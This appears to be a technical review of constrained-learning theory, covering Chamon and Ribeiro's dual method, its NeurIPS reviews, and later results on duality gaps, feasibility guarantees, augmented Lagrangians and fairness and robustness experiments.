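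Ordinary training gave 93.5% accuracy on clean test images, but the network classified none of them correctly under attacks of magnitude 0.04. Constrained training against these attacks raised accuracy under them to 85% but lowered clean accuracy to 88%. At magnitude 0.08, accuracy was only 9%. Training against attacks of magnitude 0.1 made the network more robust, but clean accuracy fell further, to 84.6%, and accuracy still dropped abruptly as the attacks grew stronger.

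Chamon and Ribeiro then drew the attack magnitude at random during training, from a distribution between 0 and 0.25 with a mean of about 0.07. The resulting network classified about 87% of clean images correctly, and 67% at magnitude 0.12. Compared with the network trained only at 0.04, it was about one percentage point less accurate on clean images but much more robust to stronger attacks. The improvement depended on the choice of constraint distribution, which the framework leaves to the user.

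On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, ordinary training gave 85.4% clean accuracy but only 5% under attacks of magnitude 0.01. Training with random magnitudes again gave higher accuracy against stronger attacks than training with a fixed one, without lowering clean accuracy further.

### Where the tests leave the theory

In all these experiments, Chamon and Ribeiro updated the multipliers after each epoch, or pass through the training data. Theorem 3 assumes that the network is almost fully trained before each update. For the 300 epochs on Adult, that would have meant up to 300 complete training runs. They state that the theorem's guarantee no longer holds with the faster schedule, but that they still observed good results. They also updated the multipliers with Adam, a method that adapts its step sizes, while the proof uses a fixed step size.

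The robustness tests also depart from the theory. The theorems assume that each constraint has a fixed distribution, but an attack is designed against a particular network, so the distribution of attacked images changes as the network learns. Chamon and Ribeiro argue that if the multipliers change slowly, the network can be treated as almost constant when updating them, and they report no instability. To save time, they trained against a 5-step attack but tested against a stronger one, which used 50 steps and kept the worst result of 10 attempts. Even a guarantee for the training distribution would not cover the stronger attack.

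The theorems also require losses between 0 and B, but the tests used the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The usual remedy, given in *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions* (2026), is to keep every predicted probability at or above some fixed amount a, so that the log loss is at most log(1/a). A minimum of 0.001, for example, gives a B of about 6.9. The divergence in the fairness constraints needs a similar minimum.

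The experiments support the algorithm as a practical method but do not test the theorems. Although violation rates on Adult and COMPAS were low, much higher rates would not have contradicted Theorem 3, because its conditions did not hold.

### The reviews and the size of the multipliers

The NeurIPS meta-review of Chamon and Ribeiro's paper called the theory and experimental setup "technically correct" and the work "of high relevance" to machine learning. The three reviewers also liked the idea, and none of them mentioned the missing step in the proof of Theorem 1. One answered the question about correctness with "Probably", and another wrote that the paper was outside their area.

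One reviewer asked why anyone would want a model with little or no difference between genders, when the purpose of data analysis might be to describe that difference. Another could not see how the theory explained the experimental results, or find out how Chamon and Ribeiro had carried out the training step.

The most technical objection was that the bound depends on the optimal multipliers, which nobody knows in advance. The reviewer asked how one could then calculate the number of examples needed, and left the score unchanged after the authors' reply, but still considered the paper a good contribution. In Theorem 2, the multipliers appear only in the fixed error ε₀, not in the sample-size formula. The objection still matters, because a user who cannot calculate ε₀ does not know how close to optimal the model will be.

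The size of the multipliers matters more in the later bound by Chamon and colleagues, where they also magnify the sampling error. If the multipliers grew with the sample size, more data might not reduce the total error. Chamon and colleagues ruled out such growth using a standard optimization result, which shows that the multipliers sum to at most B/ξ. Here ξ is the strict-feasibility margin, the amount by which some model stays below the bound in every constraint.

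At the optimal multipliers, the dual value is at most the Lagrangian of this strictly feasible model, which is at most B − ξ × (sum of the multipliers). The dual value is also at least what it would be with all multipliers at zero, which is the lowest loss in the class and so at least 0. The sum of the multipliers is therefore at most B/ξ.

In the bank's case, model C has a group error of 5% against a limit of 20%, so ξ = 0.15. With B = 1, the bound is about 6.7, while the actual multiplier is 0.4. Using the models' actual losses instead of 0 and 1, the bound falls to (0.20 − 0.10)/0.15, or about 0.67.

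The bound replaces unknown multipliers with a margin that is usually unknown too. Rahimi and colleagues point out that the margin depends on the data distributions as well as on the losses and the class of models. A bank that already has a model well below the limit can estimate its margin on fresh data, but it may not have such a model before training. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that M and ν are also often hard to estimate, and that practitioners usually choose the step size and the number of rounds by trial and error.

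## From 2021 to 2026: whether the trained model meets its constraints, and where the method is used

Theorem 2 of the 2020 paper stated that, with enough data, the dual method would bring every constraint violation below any chosen ε. Most of the later theory concerns this guarantee.

An example with two models shows the difficulty. Model A has loss 0 and a constraint score of 1, model B has loss 1 and a score of 0, and the score may be at most 0.5. Only B is feasible, so the constrained optimum is 1. The Lagrangian is 0.5λ for A and 1 − 0.5λ for B, and the smaller of these is highest at λ = 1, where both equal 0.5. Training with this best multiplier can therefore return either model, including A, which violates the constraint. Only an even mixture of the two, with loss 0.5 and score 0.5, attains the dual value. The example does not refute Theorem 2, because two models this far apart do not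 satisfy its assumptions.

### Non-convex losses

The 2020 theorems on the dual method assumed convex losses, so they did not cover error rates. Replacing an error rate with a convex substitute is risky in a constraint because, as Rahimi and colleagues point out, no general theory guarantees that a model that meets the substitute constraint also meets the original one.

In their 2023 journal paper, Chamon and colleagues proved that a classification problem can have zero duality gap even with non-convex losses. The proof requires a strictly feasible function, a decomposable class of functions and a non-atomic data distribution. A class is decomposable if, for any two functions in it, it also contains every function that equals one of them in some region of inputs and the other everywhere else. A distribution is non-atomic if no single input has positive probability.

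The bank's models show why this works. Drawing A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4 closed the gap but made the decisions random. With a decomposable class, the bank can instead divide the applicants into two fixed regions and use A in one and C in the other. If no single application has positive probability, a theorem of Lyapunov guarantees that the region for A can be chosen to contain 60% of each model's errors, both overall and within the small group. The combined rule then has the same errors as the random mixture, 14% overall and 20% in the group, but identical applications always get the same answer.

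A neural network can only approximate such a patchwork, so the fixed error from Theorem 2 remains. The full 2023 theorem also requires losses that change gradually with the prediction, but an error count changes in jumps. For error rates, Chamon and colleagues therefore used a smooth substitute and an extra assumption about predictions near the decision boundary.

### Drawing a model from the training run

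A zero duality gap concerns the optimal value and does not guarantee that training produces a good model. Chamon and colleagues state that their convergence theorem, which succeeded Theorem 3 of the 2020 paper, does not show that the final model is nearly optimal or even that it approximately satisfies the constraints. They give a separate guarantee for a model drawn at random from all the rounds of training.

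The feasibility part follows from the way the multipliers change. Each round adds η times the violation to the multiplier, and resetting negative values to zero can only raise it. If the multiplier starts at zero, the violations over T rounds therefore sum to at most the final multiplier divided by η, and their average is at most

> final multiplier / (ηT).

With a final multiplier of 2, a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the average violation on the sample is at most 0.02. This bound does not require convex losses or a rich network, but the guarantee for the loss requires a rich network and nearly exact training in each round.

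The user must store every network from the run, and the guarantee covers only the average over draws.

### What the best multipliers determine

The 2023 theorem also states that at least one model that minimizes the Lagrangian at the best multipliers is nearly feasible. With a single constraint this is right, and in the two-model example that model is B. With several constraints it can fail:

| Model | Loss | Excess over limit 1 | Excess over limit 2 |
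|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | +1 | −1 |
| B | 0.25 | −1 | +1 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −2 |

Only C is feasible. For any multipliers, at least one of A and B has a Lagrangian of at most 0.25, so the dual value is at most 0.25. Setting both multipliers to 0.1 attains this value, because A and B then have a Lagrangian of 0.25 and C has 0.6. These multipliers are therefore optimal, but A and B, which minimize the Lagrangian, each break a limit by 1.

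The example can satisfy the assumptions of the 2020 theorem and its 2023 successor. Let the three models always predict (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 2) respectively. For a prediction (u, v), let the loss be (u² + v²)/4 and the constraints be u − v ≤ 0 and −u − v ≤ 0. Every weighted average of the three predictions lies within 1.25 of one of them, so the theorems require a model with a margin of more than about 1.77. C, which predicts (0, 2), has a margin of 2. The guarantee of near-feasibility therefore needs a further condition when there are several constraints.

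This happens because the multipliers determine only an average. The average of A and B in the table meets both limits exactly, though neither model does. Rahimi and colleagues say this problem led Agarwal, Cotter and their colleagues to return randomized classifiers.

### A bound for a single model

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, measured how often violations occur during training. They trained a small network on COMPAS, with constraints on how much its predictions could change with gender or race. After accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one constraint in 85% of iterations, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would usually give an infeasible model.

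They then bounded the size of the violations. Their argument starts from the full class of functions that the network imitates. If the main loss is strongly convex in the prediction, that class has exactly one minimizer for each set of multipliers. At the best multipliers this minimizer is the constrained solution, so there is no second function to average it with. Elenter and colleagues next bound the effect of replacing the function with a network at the same multipliers, and the effect of the network having slightly different best multipliers. Together these show that the constraint values of any minimizing network differ from those of the ideal solution by at most

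> M × [1 + κ(1 + Δ)] × √(2m × (Mν/μ₀) × (1 + sum of the multipliers)).

Here m is the number of constraints, μ₀ is the curvature of the main loss, κ measures how badly conditioned the problem is, and Δ bounds the multiplier sums for the network and the full class. As before, ν is the network's approximation error and M limits how fast the losses change.

The square root makes this bound much weaker than the one on the loss in Theorem 2. If ν is 0.01 and every other constant is 1, the fixed error in the loss is 0.02, but the bound on the violation is 0.6. Lowering that bound to 0.02 would require a ν 900 times smaller. More data therefore cannot remove the error in feasibility either, although a richer network reduces it.

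The bound also requires that, at the solution, no constraint's gradient be a combination of the others' gradients. It uses true averages, so it doesn't account for sampling error.

The experimental results were better than the bound. The last network had about the same accuracy and constraint satisfaction as one drawn at random from the same training run, so the frequent violations were small. Giving the network more information about each person, which made the model class richer, reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

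### Adding a quadratic penalty

*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) replaces the Lagrangian with an augmented Lagrangian, an idea from the 1970s. The augmented Lagrangian adds λv + αv² to the objective for a violation v, and subtracts at most λ²/(4α) when a constraint is satisfied with room to spare.

This solves the bank's original problem, in which no penalty weight selects model B. With λ = 0.4 and α = 10, the totals are 24% for A, 16% for B and 19.6% for C. B has the lowest total, which equals the constrained optimum. Geometrically, the straight line that had to touch the cost curve from below becomes a parabola, which can touch the curve inside a dent.

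Boero and colleagues proved that the augmented problem has zero duality gap without assuming a rich network. They concluded that constrained problems are PACC learnable, and not merely near-PACC learnable, so the fixed error of Theorem 2 disappears. Their bound on the error in the loss is

> (2 + sum of the multipliers) × ζ + αmζ²,

where ζ is the sampling error. They assume smooth losses and conditions on the gradients and curvature at the solution, which are hard to check for a neural network.

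The bound shrinks with more data only if λ and α do not grow too fast. They grow too fast in the authors' counterexample to constrained ERM. The better model there violates a sample constraint by roughly 1/√N, so excluding it requires a λ of order √N or an α of order N. With ζ of order 1/√N, the resulting error, λζ or αζ², does not shrink. The conditions at the solution rule out such cases. Rahimi and colleagues add that α needs tuning and that the method is prone to numerical problems.

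On COMPAS, changing the recorded gender changed 1.5% of predictions for the augmented method's last network, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary method's last network. Networks drawn at random from the ordinary run did about as well as the augmented method's last network. The practical gain is therefore that one network can be used instead of many.

### Dependence on the data distribution

The 2023 bound shows how much the dependence that Rahimi and colleagues criticize can matter. A smaller strict-feasibility margin allows larger multipliers, which magnify the sampling error. The bank's margin of 0.15 magnifies it by a factor of at most 7.7. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, the bank would need up to 59 times as many examples to compensate. If the applicants were different and the bank's best model for the group had an error of 19%, the margin would be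 0.01 and the bank would need up to about 10,000 times as many, even with the same models and losses. This criticism applies to Theorems 2 and 3 of the 2020 paper. The repaired version of Theorem 1, with loosened sample constraints, uses no margin.

Rahimi and colleagues also showed that the fixed errors vanish when a kernel method replaces the neural network and its function class grows with the sample. A kernel method builds functions from similarities between data points. As the class grows, it can approximate a decomposable class more and more closely, while the sampling error still shrinks. The dual value then converges to the constrained optimum, even for non-convex losses.

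Whether the returned model becomes feasible depends on the closure–realization gap, which is the largest distance between an average of constraint values that the multipliers allow and the values that some single minimizer achieves. In the example with two models and one constraint, this distance is 0.5. The gap is zero if, at the best multipliers, almost every input has only one best prediction. The method then learns a feasible and nearly optimal model, provided that the minimizers on the sample approach those for the population. Rahimi and colleagues say this last condition is the one assumption that readers may reasonably doubt.

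They also constructed a problem with a gap of 1/4, in which the method can return a model that violates the constraint by 1/4 no matter how much data it has. Their theorem does not cover neural networks of fixed size, for which the bound of Elenter and colleagues remains more relevant.

### Comparisons with fixed penalties

*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) extended the dual method to constraints that require a quantity to equal a given value. No model can satisfy an equality with a margin, so the earlier theorems, which require one, do not apply. The new bound has an additional term for how far slightly infeasible weights can be from feasible ones. It again covers the optimal value but not whether the trained model satisfies the constraints.

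One of their tests compares constraints with fixed penalty weights. They trained a network to solve an equation for a quantity carried along by a flow, given its starting values and its behavior at the boundary. Averaged over five runs, the error was 2.46% with fixed weights and 0.62% with constraints. On a harder version, the error was 56% with fixed weights and 31% with constraints, with a spread of about 25 percentage points in each case.

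Barthakur and Chamon suggest that the improvement may come from the larger weights that the multipliers gave the boundary conditions. If so, larger fixed weights might have worked as well, and the benefit of the dual method is that it finds the weights automatically.

Constraints did not always help. When Barthakur and Chamon required a network to fit every class of a 100-class image dataset exactly, test accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary training. The multipliers were still informative, with a correlation of 0.89 between a class's multiplier and its test error.

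The robustness tests of Chamon and colleagues give a better reason to prefer multipliers to a fixed weight. While they trained an image classifier to resist attacks, the multiplier rose above 200 early on and ended between 0 and 0.5, a change that a fixed weight cannot make. The classifier was more accurate on clean images than one trained only on attacked images, but training it took two to five times as many passes through the data.

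All these comparisons come from researchers who developed the method, and none includes an extensive search for the best fixed weights as a baseline.

### Requirements for every case

*Everywhere Learning*, the 2026 paper by Boero and colleagues, returns to the pointwise constraints of the 2020 paper. These can be hard to learn, even in a small example where the learner must minimize (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x between 0 and 1. The solution is θ = 0, but a learner with a sample can only keep θ at or below the smallest x in that sample. If x is uniform, the smallest x is about 0.001 with 1,000 examples. If the probability of a value below x falls like e^(−1/x) as x approaches 0, the smallest x is about 0.14 with 1,000 examples and still about 0.07 with a million.

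Such cases can be identified by their multipliers, which become very large where a constraint matters a lot but data is rare. Boero and colleagues therefore cap each multiplier at a value γ. This is equivalent to allowing violations but adding a penalty of γ per unit of violation to the training objective, so training relaxes the constraints that would increase the objective most if enforced.

They tested this on predicting whether a team of AI agents would solve a programming task, given the task and a description of how the agents work together. The model had to keep its loss below a limit on every example. The tasks came from two collections, MBPP and the much smaller HumanEval. Compared with ordinary training, training with this limit raised accuracy on HumanEval by 10% in relative terms and lowered it on MBPP by 0.7%. The loss on MBPP rose by 41%, mostly because the model became less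 confident about examples it still classified correctly.

For a neural network, their theory guarantees only that at least one minimizer is good. But they give a quantity that a user can compute after training to judge how close a particular model is to optimal.

The same paper proposes a formulation for fine-tuning language models in which the model stays as close as possible to the original while assigning at least a set probability to correct answers on the new task. In *Learning Samples Importance*, Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026) trained a second model to predict the multipliers, including those for new examples. They applied this method to making a language model forget chosen material and to running power grids. Their theorem bounds the returned model's average constraint violation, again assuming a strongly convex main loss and a rich network.

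### Who chooses the requirements

In a keynote at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, Chamon argued for "engineered intelligence" that explicitly does what people want. But people may want the wrong thing or state it badly, and Chamon and Ribeiro had already warned in their 2020 paper that much depends on the choice of constraints.

In experiments on COMPAS, for example, Barthakur and Chamon required the share of positive predictions to equal a chosen rate in every group. A rate of 50% gave the same accuracy as only requiring each group's rate to match that of the whole population. Rates of 10% and 90% produced classifiers that gave nearly everyone the same prediction.
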